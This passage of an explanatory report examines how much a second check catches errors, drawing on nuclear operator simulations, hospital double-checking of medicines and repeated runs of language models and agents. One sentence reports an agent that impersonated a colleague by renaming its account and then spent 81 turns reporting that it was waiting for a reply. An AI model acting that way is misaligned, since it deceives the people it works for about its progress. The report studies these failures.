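To isolate self-checking, Park and colleagues used SHEEP, an American project in which each person operates a simplified simulator alone. The participants were 36 licensed Korean operators and 36 nuclear engineering students. The project used two simulators, the simpler Rancor and the Compact Nuclear Simulator (CNS), which is closer to a real plant.

| Simulator | Participants | Errors | Corrected by the same person | Non-recovery |
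|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rancor | Students | 68 | 6 | 91% |
| Rancor | Licensed operators | 52 | 12 | 77% |
| CNS | Students | 82 | 0 | 100% |
| CNS | Licensed operators | 27 | 3 | 89% |

Park and colleagues conclude that self-correction is rarer in more complex simulators. This is plausible, but for the licensed operators the difference between the simulators is small enough to be due to chance.

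The individual cases are more informative about how self-correction happens. Some people noticed an error within seconds, often because the equipment responded in an obvious way. Those who didn't usually needed something to bring them back to the error. All three corrections on the CNS came when a later procedure step returned the operator to the same equipment. This supports EPRI's insistence on a second cue.

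After a feedwater pump failed, one student opened the wrong procedure, noticed the mistake when reading its entry conditions, and switched to the right one without fully understanding why it was right. This counts as a recovery in the data. However, the student had corrected the action but not necessarily the understanding behind it, and so might still have been more likely than usual to make another mistake.

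### The measurements against the handbook values

The measured non-recovery probabilities are far higher than most values analysts use. THERP allows 0.1 for a routine check with a list, and Park and colleagues quote typical EPRI multipliers of 0.1 for self-review and 0.5 for extra crew. Using both multipliers would leave 5% of errors uncorrected, compared with 74% in the digital control rooms. In the worked example, a non-recovery probability of 0.74 would give a final value of 0.0074, about 12 times the result under low dependence.

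We can also roughly estimate what colleagues contributed if we assume that licensed operators in a full digital control room corrected themselves as rarely as they did on the CNS. Dividing the crew's non-recovery probability by the individual's then gives the share of errors the individual left uncorrected that colleagues also failed to correct. This share is 48% for gathering information, 87% for planning and 98% for carrying out actions. Only the first is close to THERP's 0.5 for a two-person team.

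This estimate is fragile because the CNS figures for these activities are based on 12, 6 and 9 errors. Using the Rancor figures instead puts the colleagues' share above 100% for planning and for carrying out actions, which is impossible. Park and colleagues conclude only that multiplying separate factors for self-checking and peer-checking is reasonable, and that the values may need adjusting.

The comparison is also unfair to the handbook in some ways. THERP's 0.1 applies to someone assigned to check a particular piece of work in normal operation, while most of the HuREX scenarios were accidents or equipment faults. The HuREX calculation counts every error as an opportunity for recovery, whether or not there was a cue, a checker or any need to correct it. The SHEEP data also include errors that shut down the reactor and could not be undone. A training run may also end before a later shift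 or an outside specialist would have been involved.

The data show that having several trained people in a control room doesn't by itself justify a non-recovery probability of 0.1, but they don't show that a careful, assigned check misses seven errors in ten. To measure what a second person adds, researchers would need to compare the same work with and without the check, which is easier to arrange for giving medicines in a hospital than for operating a reactor.

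## Double-checking of medicines in hospitals

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before the first nurse gives it to the patient. Researchers can watch the nurses, record how they check each dose, and later compare the dose with the prescription. This is why they have learned more about one person checking another from nursing than from almost any other kind of work.

### What observers saw in a children's hospital

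Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, argues that hospitals should stop requiring double-checks, relying largely on two studies by Westbrook's own team. The first, published in 2021, took place at a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney. Seven trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers recorded each drug and dose, and how the nurses checked them, without seeing the patient's chart. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked a dose then compared the record with the chart, ignoring errors of timing.

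Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Each nurse was supposed to check the order, the calculation and the prepared medicine without hearing from the other what to expect. The nurses completed a double-check of some kind for 93.5% of the doses, but an independent one for only 36 doses, or 1%. The rest of the double-checks were what researchers call primed checks, in which one nurse told the other at least one of the details to be checked.

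| Hospital policy | Double-check | Doses | Errors per 100 doses | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Done | 3,332 | 72 | 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) |
| Required | Missing or incomplete | 231 | 71 | |
| Optional | Done | 416 | 29 | 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) |
| Optional | Missing or incomplete | 1,161 | 37 | |

The odds ratio compares the odds of an error with and without the check, adjusted for differences between the nurses, patients and circumstances. A value of 1 means no difference. When the odds ratio is below 1, the ratio of the error probabilities lies between it and 1. So even at the favourable end of the interval, the required check prevented at most 35% of the faulty doses, and the non-recovery probability was 0.65 or higher. THERP's corresponding value for the other member of a two-person team is 0.5.

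However, the unchecked doses were not a random sample. If nurses skipped the check mainly on doses that looked easy, the comparison would understate the benefit of checking.

When the check was optional, checked doses had fewer errors. Only seven of those 416 checks were independent, so independence can't explain the difference. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, so they may have asked when they were unsure of something. A colleague who was told about a specific doubt would know what to look for. The nurses who asked may also have been more careful.

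### How a second check loses its independence

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) is an American organisation that advises hospitals on drug safety. *Independent Double Checks* (ISMP, 2019) gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The colleague now knows the answer and only has to agree with it. To catch a wrong dose reliably, the colleague would have to read the order and work out the dose before hearing the figure. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, only a quarter of staff regarded independence as essential, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together.

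Even if the first nurse says nothing, both nurses read the same label and order. ISMP distinguishes errors that arise within a person, such as a slip in arithmetic, from errors caused by the surroundings, such as a badly designed package. A second person will rarely make the same slip in arithmetic but may well misread the same package, which is an example of static causal dependence.

Each nurse may also take less care because of the other, the first because a check is coming and the second because the first is competent. Rank can make matters worse. In one simulation, some experienced nurses talked a less experienced partner out of acting on an error that the partner had correctly suspected. A nurse working alone might have corrected it. The usual formulas for recovery multiply the probability of the original error by a number no greater than 1, so they cannot represent a checker who does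 harm.

Finally, the check becomes a habit. The Sydney policy called for about 1,250 second checks a day across the hospital. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), a simulation of giving opioids, staff completed a median of one of the double-check's seven items. Only 48% checked the dose, the item completed most often. Watson and Sides (2018), in *Check Mate*, found the same problem at a British nuclear company, where two-person checks had become superficial. Operators there had also come to take other safety-critical checks less seriously, including those meant to be independent.

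### Less effort when two people share the job

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) tested for it in two experiments. Participants handled several tasks at once, including monitoring and cross-checking an automated system. Some did the monitoring alone, and others shared it with a partner.

People who shared the task and expected only the team's performance to be evaluated each made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Two such partners together did no better than one person. Pairs who expected feedback on their individual performance worked about as hard as people on their own, and together they found more failures.

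The 25% drop is probably not enough to explain why the first group of pairs had no advantage. If a person alone finds 60% of failures, the drop leaves each partner finding 45%, and the pair would find 70% if their misses were independent. The drop would cancel the pair's advantage only if a person alone found about 89% or more. Below that, either the partners tended to miss the same failures, perhaps because both stopped monitoring when their other tasks got busy, or the experiment was too small to detect the remaining advantage.

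In Westbrook's second study, published in 2026, nurses had to do their double-checks independently. The study involved 82 nurses from two children's hospitals in 41 simulated sessions, with two nurses in each. Each pair prepared medicines containing planted errors, using both single checks and independent double-checks in random order. The last column of the table is calculated from the single-check figures.

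| Nurses | Errors found, single check | Errors found, independent double-check | Expected if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 78% | 89% |
| Under five years' experience | 73% | 67% | 93% |
| Five years or more | 63% | 83% | 86% |

A single nurse missed 33.7% of the errors and a pair missed 22.3%. If the first nurse in a pair missed as many as a nurse working alone, the second missed 66% of the errors the first had missed, which gives a degree of dependence of 0.49. That is almost exactly THERP's high level, even though the nurses were following the rules for independence. Some of the dependence is presumably due to the planted errors, since an obscure error is hard for anyone to spot.

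But the first nurse did not do as well as a nurse working alone. Westbrook writes that each nurse was 10% less likely to detect errors when working in a pair, although the pair together found more than a nurse working alone. Allowing for the 10% loss lowers the degree of dependence to about 0.33.

Among the less experienced nurses, the pair found slightly fewer errors than one nurse alone. The difference could be due to chance, but THERP's equations can't produce it with any degree of dependence between 0 and 1, because they take the first person's error rate as fixed. A person who expects a check may make more errors. An analyst who measures error rates in people working alone, and then multiplies them by a non-recovery probability, will overestimate the benefit of the check.

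### What the reviews could not establish

Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, in *Double checking the administration of medicines* (2012), found 16 articles, only three of them with quantitative results, and judged the evidence insufficient to support or refute double-checking. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), reached much the same conclusion from 13 studies, three of which they rated as good. Seven of the 13 compared error rates, three recorded whether the checks were independent, and none measured harm to patients.

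The trials of double-checking have serious weaknesses. In one, nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the records of the single-check group. People underreport their errors, so this favoured double-checking. The largest trial covered 129,234 doses on three wards for elderly patients and found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checks and 2.98 without. That is 29% fewer errors, or one recorded error avoided for about every 1,160 extra checks. The trial relied partly on voluntary incident reports, so the true number of errors was probably much higher.

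In its reply to the review, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* (2019), ISMP pointed out that all seven studies that compared errors had favoured double-checking. If double-checking had no effect, all seven would favour it by chance about once in 128 times. This argument would be strong if the studies were sound, but a shared bias would also make them agree. ISMP's count is also generous, because in a study of 12 rural hospitals, 9 of 10 errors reached the patient despite a double-check, compared with 16 of 23 after a single check.

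Results from other industries are no more encouraging. A 2023 review of fields such as aviation and chemical processing found no improvement in error detection when two people checked instead of one (cited in Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026, *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)*).

### Rare errors and deterrence

ISMP's better argument is that double-checks shouldn't be judged by their average effect on errors. It has long recommended them only for a few drugs and tasks where a mistake could be catastrophic, such as insulin or chemotherapy given into a vein. Most of the errors in the Sydney study were far less dangerous. A check that didn't reduce those errors might still prevent an occasional death.

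The existing studies can't rule this out. Suppose a fatal error occurs once in 10,000 doses and a second check halves the rate. At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, a study would need about 470,000 doses with the check and as many without it to detect the difference. The Sydney observers saw 5,140 doses. An American children's intensive care unit stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk drugs and saw no rise in reported errors or deaths among 4,417 patients over 40 months. The data covered about 38,000 doses, so the result is reassuring about common errors but provides little evidence about very rare ones.

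Some evidence supports ISMP's position. A 2021 hospital audit, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors in public and private hospitals*, found that errors were less likely to be harmful where staff had double-checked. But the audit covered only errors that had already happened, and staff may have double-checked different drugs from the ones they checked alone. The Sydney study also rated severity and found no significant link between severity and required checks.

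A check might also deter errors, because people take more care when they expect a colleague to look. The Sydney study should have captured any such benefit, because its reviewer counted the errors that remained, regardless of who had prevented the others. It would not have captured a general habit of care that nurses carried over to unchecked doses. Cymek's results with pairs suggest that people take more care when they expect someone to evaluate their own work, and less when they merely share responsibility. Deterrence is more plausible for theft, since hospitals also use double-checks to stop staff from diverting opioids, and a check could do this well while missing most honest mistakes.

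Double-checking may have these benefits, but each second check in Sydney took the checking nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, which added up to about 133 hours a day across the hospital. Patients can wait longer for pain relief or antibiotics while a nurse looks for a colleague. A fair test of double-checking would also have to measure the harm from these delays.

### Making a check more independent

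Concealing the first nurse's answer from the second is the most obvious way to make their checks independent. The reasoning is good, but none of the studies in the 2019 review compared error rates for independent and primed checks. The 2026 trial didn't either, because it compared independent pairs with single nurses. Nurses in that trial overwhelmingly considered independent checks unworkable on a busy ward.

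More direct evidence supports telling the checker exactly what to look at. ISMP cites a simulation in which a second nurse had to notice that a medicine was for the wrong patient. Nurses caught 15% of these errors with a general checklist and 80% with one that specifically prompted them to verify the patient's identity. ISMP also states that double-checks can detect up to 95% of errors, which would cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. That figure comes from studies of pharmacies dispensing drugs, so it may not hold at the bedside.

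Individual feedback restored the benefit of a second person in Cymek's experiments. A hospital could copy this by recording each nurse's result separately, instead of collecting two signatures for one result. No trial on real wards seems to have tested this.

A check can also use a different source of information. A barcode scanner compares the package with the electronic order and is unaffected by what the nurse expects to read. ISMP considers scanning more reliable than a second nurse for confirming the drug, dose and patient. With scanning, 4 of 12 errors in the rural hospitals reached the patient, a much lower share than with double-checks, though the numbers are tiny. A scanner won't detect a wrongly programmed infusion pump, and ISMP still prefers a second person for checking pump settings.

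Nuclear plants separate the checker from the original worker by time and distance. This prevents conversation and shared distraction, but both people still see any misleading label. Watson and Sides found no evidence on the effectiveness of this or the industry's other types of check.

Hospitals could also require fewer checks, so that nurses have time to do them properly. The lower error rate after optional checks in Sydney fits this idea. *Medical error in neonatal units* (2026), a survey of 89 Italian newborn units, found some evidence against it. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked everything. But units with no double-checks did not differ significantly from those that checked everything, which would be surprising if double-checking explained the difference. Units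 that had more errors, or reported them more honestly, may have been more likely to single out high-alert drugs for checking.

Training and reminders can increase the number of checks that nurses complete. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, found only four studies of such efforts and described the evaluations as limited and inconsistent. They attributed missed checks mostly to interruptions, heavy workloads and having no colleague available. In Sydney, where nurses already completed over 90% of required checks, getting them to complete more in the same way would have achieved little.

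Fylan and colleagues plan to have one nurse check most medicines alone on six wards and services in three English hospital trusts. New or temporary staff will be encouraged to ask a colleague about a specific point, such as a difficult calculation. The study will compare the wards and services before and after the change, mainly to find out whether a full randomised trial is practical.

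## Repeated samples from one language model

A language model can attempt a task again with no trace of its first attempt, whereas a nurse asked to check a syringe has often already heard what the dose should be. If the user opens a new session and enters the same prompt, the first answer cannot affect the second, which rules out dynamic causal dependence. Static causal dependence remains, because the same model is working on the same task.

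### How two attempts can differ

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. One early pick can change the rest of the answer, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

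At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, but runs can still differ. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, using temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The same model often succeeded on one run and failed on another run of the same task. Possible reasons include rounding errors, which depend on the order of the arithmetic and on how many other requests the server is handling.

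Repeated runs of one model on one task are like tosses of the same biased coin. The runs are independent, so if each fails with probability p, two runs both fail with probability p².

### Why one failure makes another likely

The runs stop being independent when we don't know how hard the task is. Suppose someone picks a task at random from a large set. The chance that one attempt fails is the average of p over the set, and the chance that two attempts both fail is the average of p². So:

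P(second attempt fails | first failed) = mean of p² / mean of p

Suppose a model fails 90 of 100 tasks only 1% of the time, but fails the other 10 tasks 91% of the time.

mean of p = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.10

mean of p² = 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² = 0.0829

The model fails 10% of the time on average, but after one failure the chance of a second on the same task is 83%. The first failure doesn't affect the second attempt, but it means the task is probably one of the hard ones, just as a crew's failure can be evidence of a bad procedure.

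| Attempts at the same task | All fail, if independent | All fail, in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 6.2% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 3.9% |

The degree of dependence is (0.829 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 0.81, which is between THERP's high and complete levels. Since both attempts have the same overall failure rate, it is also the correlation between their errors. In general, it equals the variance of p divided by m(1 − m), where m is the mean of p. It is 0 if all tasks are equally hard, and 1 if the model always fails some tasks and never fails the rest.

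A model's degree of dependence therefore varies with the mix of tasks. If only one task in 100 were hard, instead of ten, it would be 0.43. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's reliability relative to an operational profile, the mix of tasks a user gives the model. Dependence also needs to be stated relative to that profile.

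Dependence also makes test results less informative. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials. If a tester ran 200 tasks from the example ten times each, the 2,000 results would estimate the average failure rate about as precisely as 240 independent ones.

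We can't predict from pairs of attempts how much many retries would help. Suppose instead that 8.3% of tasks were impossible for the model and that it failed 1.9% of its attempts at the rest. The average failure rate and the degree of dependence would be the same as before. But after 50 attempts at each task, 8.3% of tasks would still be unsolved, compared with less than 0.1% in the original example.

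### Programs written by different people

This calculation predates language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, considered the proportion of programmers who would write a program that fails on a given input. They showed that the probability of two independently written programs failing together is the square of this proportion, averaged over inputs, so the failures are independent only if every input is equally hard. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* credits them with the first major breakthrough in modelling diversity between separately written programs.

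Eckhardt and Lee illustrated the effect of dependence with made-up but plausible numbers. In their example, a program fails on one input in 5,000, and a vote among five programs would cut failures about a hundredfold. If the programs failed independently, the reduction would be more than 100,000-fold.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption with real programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the universities of Virginia and California worked separately to write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. In 1984, Knight and Leveson ran every version on the same million randomly generated tests.

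Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed less than 1% of the time. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, including two in which eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer works with limited precision.

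The evidence against independence is very strong, but the average dependence was weak. The published counts imply that when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same test 1.8% of the time, compared with an average failure rate of 0.07%. That gives a degree of dependence of about 0.018, below THERP's low level. Some pairs were much more closely linked. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one California program failed on all of them.

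Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not apply to other programming problems. It is still a useful contrast with repeated runs of one language model, where the "programmer" is the same each time.

### Evidence from repeated runs

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, analysed public records of agents that had attempted the same tasks many times. In one set of records, an agent using the model Qwen3-Coder-480B made about 67,000 attempts at 6,306 programming tasks, an average of more than ten per task, and failed 52% of the time. If the tasks had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would almost always have included both successes and failures, but only 28% of tasks had both.

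In another set, two models attempted each of 500 programming tasks ten times, and only 41% and 35% of the tasks had both successes and failures. One agent solved one of these tasks nine times and a similar-looking task from the same software project only once. Scoring each attempt's risk only from its task's failure rate would have ranked a failed attempt above a successful one up to 94.5% of the time. These scores can't distinguish two attempts at the same task. For such pairs, monitors that used the early part of each attempt ranked the failed one as riskier 50 to 55% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance.

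*AOI (2026)* describes a smaller test, in which an agent that diagnoses faults in cloud computing systems attempted each of 86 tasks five times. It solved 14 tasks every time, 43 sometimes and 29 never. These counts give a degree of dependence of roughly 0.4 to 0.6, around the high level on THERP's scale. *AOI* treats the 29 unsolved tasks as beyond the agent's abilities, but five attempts can't establish that, because an agent that fails a task 80% of the time will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time.

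Rabanser and colleagues measure something closely related. Their consistency score averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, so a task counts as 1 if the agent always gets the same result and 0 if it fails half the time. The score equals 1 − 4m(1 − m)(1 − a), where a is the degree of dependence. For an agent that fails half of its attempts overall, it is simply a. (With only five runs per task, the measured score tends to be somewhat too high.)

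They treat high consistency as desirable, which makes sense for someone who needs to predict what an agent will do. But an agent that always fails the same tasks is also perfectly consistent, and retrying those tasks is pointless. The low consistency they found is a problem for a user who relies on one attempt, but it makes a second attempt more likely to help, provided the user can recognise a success.

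All this assumes that runs are independent once the task is fixed. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether that assumption can explain why samples agree on wrong answers. They used some of a model's runs to estimate how often it gave each answer to each question. They then drew independent answers at those rates and compared the simulated agreement with the agreement in a held-out run. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the observed agreement.

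In three of four sets of results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a simulation that gave every question the same difficulty predicted that at most 0.6% of votes would settle on a wrong answer. The actual figures were 42 to 60%.

GPT-4.1 also showed more agreement than independent draws could explain, even after accounting for each question's difficulty. On a set of open-ended mathematics problems, the simulation reproduced only 59 to 78% of the agreement. Data collection could be the cause. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, notes that members of a graduate course collected the samples by running the model separately, with no record of the exact version. If the model or its settings differed between students, samples from one student's run would resemble each other more than samples from different runs.

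### What a vote can and cannot fix

People often take the most common answer among repeated samples, a technique called self-consistency that can improve accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI (2026)* gives the example of Google's PaLM model, which answered 56.5% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly with one sample and 74.4% with a vote among 40.

A majority vote pushes the chance of a correct answer on each task closer to 0 or 1. *Odds Law (2026)* proves that as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. In the 100-task example, that share is 10%, the same as the failure rate of a single attempt.

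Suppose we take five samples and count the vote as wrong when at least three are wrong. On the easy tasks, the failure rate falls from 1% to about one in 100,000. On the hard ones, it rises from 91% to 99.4%. The overall rate is 9.9%, so the four extra samples barely help. If all the errors were independent, it would be 0.9%. A user with a reliable test for correct answers, such as a proof checker, would fail only when all five samples are wrong, which happens 6.2% of the time.

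Real votes can do better than this if the wrong answers differ from one another. A correct answer that appears in only 30% of samples wins if every wrong answer is less common. Such differences are less likely to help on multiple-choice questions, which have few wrong options.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Compared with a single sample, a vote among 64 samples lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of questions for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second. This is possible because accuracy on a question the model answers correctly 20% of the time can fall by at most 20 points, while accuracy on one it answers correctly 40% of the time can rise by up to 60.

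Strong agreement was also a poor sign of correctness. On the questions where the samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 53% of the time for one model and 29% for the other.

Larger models can have the same problem. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote among three runs of Google's Gemini scored 77.4% on questions about videos, slightly below the 78.5% for a single plain run. The runs often made the same mistake, such as counting an object twice because it appeared in two shots.

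Some researchers express the loss as a number of "effective votes". If n samples have an error correlation of r, they are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. In an example from *Model Capability Dominates (2026)*, eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent attempts. At a correlation of 0.81, as in the 100-task example, even an unlimited number of attempts is worth less than 1.24. The formula describes how steady the vote share is, not how often the majority is right, so a thousand samples can give a very steady majority for a wrong answer.

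### When wrong answers match

Comparing two samples can also catch errors. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, and a person can investigate. The comparison misses an error in the first sample only if the second gives the same wrong answer. The non-recovery probability is therefore at least the chance that the second sample fails after the first has failed, multiplied by the chance that two wrong answers match.

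Althoubi took eight samples per problem and measured how often the wrong answers matched. The models included two versions of Qwen3, which can answer directly or after writing out a chain of reasoning. The table gives results for the larger version on four of the five tests.

| Test | Type of answer | Wrong answers match, without reasoning | Wrong answers match, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
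| AIME (mathematics) | Open | 10% | 19% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Open | 30% | 49% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | Ten options | 59% | 77% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Four options | 61% | 74% |

If the model chose evenly among the wrong options on GPQA-Diamond, two wrong answers would match a third of the time. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning in all ten comparisons of the two versions on the five tests. Reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct from roughly 37% to 14%. Errors were therefore rarer with reasoning, but harder to catch by comparing samples.

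In the 100-task example, the second attempt fails 83% of the time after a first failure. If the two wrong answers matched 19% of the time, comparing two samples would miss 16% of errors. If they matched 74% of the time, it would miss 62%, which is worse than THERP's 50% for the other member of a two-person team.

Matching is harder to define for computer code, because two programs can fail for the same reason without being identical. *NovelAPIBench (2026)* took five samples per programming task and sorted the failures by type. Of the tasks with at least one failure, 38 to 53% had more than one type of failure, compared with the 61 to 80% expected if the types were shuffled at random among tasks. So a model that fails a task again tends to fail it in the same way, though far from always.

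### Writing the same specification in two languages

Having a model express its answer in a different form can make its wrong answers match less often. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, tried this with formal specifications, which are precise logical statements of what a program should do. A language model can write a specification from an ordinary description, and software can then check code against it. But if the specification is wrong, the check can accept faulty code.

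The model generated 30 specifications for each task. One task asked for the last position in a list at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Five of the 30 were right. Eight shared the same mistake, which allowed −1 even when such a position existed, so a vote chose a wrong specification.

As a remedy, they cut ten of the model's specifications into fragments in two different ways, and each set of fragments becomes the vocabulary of a small artificial language. The model writes ten new specifications in each language, and the software accepts a specification only if it can prove it equivalent to one written in the other language. The languages divide up the same logic differently, so the model can't just copy a specification's structure from one to the other.

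To see whether this made errors less alike, Dai and colleagues counted how often the two specifications in a pair had the same meaning when both were wrong.

| Programming tasks | Both written in one ordinary language | One from each artificial language |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (easier) | 25.2% | 21.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (harder) | 10.1% | 5.7% |

The reduction is about an eighth on the easier tasks and over two-fifths on the harder ones. These figures do not account for how often both specifications are wrong, so they are not degrees of dependence as THERP defines them.

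Averaged over tasks, the accepted specifications were correct about 22 percentage points more often than those chosen by a vote. One drawback was that the method accepted at least one specification for only 30% of the easier tasks and 9% of the harder ones, compared with 73% and 49% for voting. The low acceptance rates were largely justified, because the model's initial specifications included a correct one for only 39% of the easier tasks and 13% of the harder ones.

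The method still accepted some wrong specifications, which made up 39% of its 216 failures. In most of these cases, none of the initial specifications was right. Both languages take their vocabulary from the initial specifications, so a misunderstanding shared by all of them can persist in either language.

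## Language-model agents that act on their own earlier mistakes

The steps of a single attempt at a task can affect each other, unlike separate attempts. At each step, the agent's model reads the text so far and writes an action, such as a command or a web search. Software carries out the action, then adds the action and its result to the text the model reads at the next step. A false statement at step 5 is therefore part of the input at step 6, and usually at every later step too. A wrong action can also change the files or accounts that later steps depend on. Both are forms of dynamic causal dependence.

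*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

### Planted errors in a running total

To find out whether earlier errors cause later ones, researchers have to vary the errors while keeping the task the same. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this with simple sums in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge or plan of its own, so any mistake was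 in carrying out known steps. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of seven models in this part of the study, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The models stayed almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only add two numbers, so the difficulty came from doing both while keeping track of the total.

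The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the errors in it. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measuring accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, so length had some effect. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Because they decided which earlier answers were wrong, the effect can't be due to some runs being harder than others.

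Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. Those with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) were almost perfect at turn 100 if the history contained no errors, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict how a text continues, and the most likely continuation of a page of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

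Reasoning before answering removed the effect of earlier mistakes in one family of models. Versions of Qwen3 trained to write out their reasoning were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Prompting Gemma 3, which had no such training, to reason step by step did not remove the effect. The Qwen3 models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. They may have worked out the total again from the list of words, which would make each turn close to a fresh attempt. An agent can start again like this only if the text still contains everything it needs, and an agent that has overwritten a file may not be able to.

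Sinha and colleagues also tried several fixes:

- They asked models to recheck the total on every turn. This helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text soon filled the space available. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the recheck.
- They showed the model only its most recent turns. This helped, but it suits a running total unusually well, because the next step requires only the latest figure.
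- They took a majority vote among several answers on each turn, which helped only slightly.

### Wrong drafts and newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the running-total experiment on models released in 2026. The nearest test is in *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which gave 11 reasoning models problems accompanied by an incorrect draft solution. The prompt told the models to check the draft before writing their own solution. The models also attempted the same problems without a draft. The table averages the results for five of the models over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

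| Model | Correct with no draft | Correct after one wrong draft | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | 14 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 16 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 33 |

Qwen3-32B lost 16 points, even though reasoning protected its model family in the running-total experiment. This is probably because a draft contains a plausible argument to follow, while a wrong total is only a number. In a puzzle where the structure of two solutions can be compared exactly, the solutions that models wrote after seeing a wrong draft resembled it more than those they wrote from scratch.

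Telling the model that the draft was wrong did not restore its accuracy on most tests. GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate when it repeatedly revised its own answer, while a vote among fresh attempts became more accurate.

The small drops for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, both released in 2025, suggest that stronger models resist a wrong draft better. But one wrong draft is a milder test than a long history of errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that ten frontier and open-weight models became more likely to repeat errors as the number of wrong answers in the text grew. Including artificial errors in training made models more resistant, though not immune.

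### How often agents correct themselves

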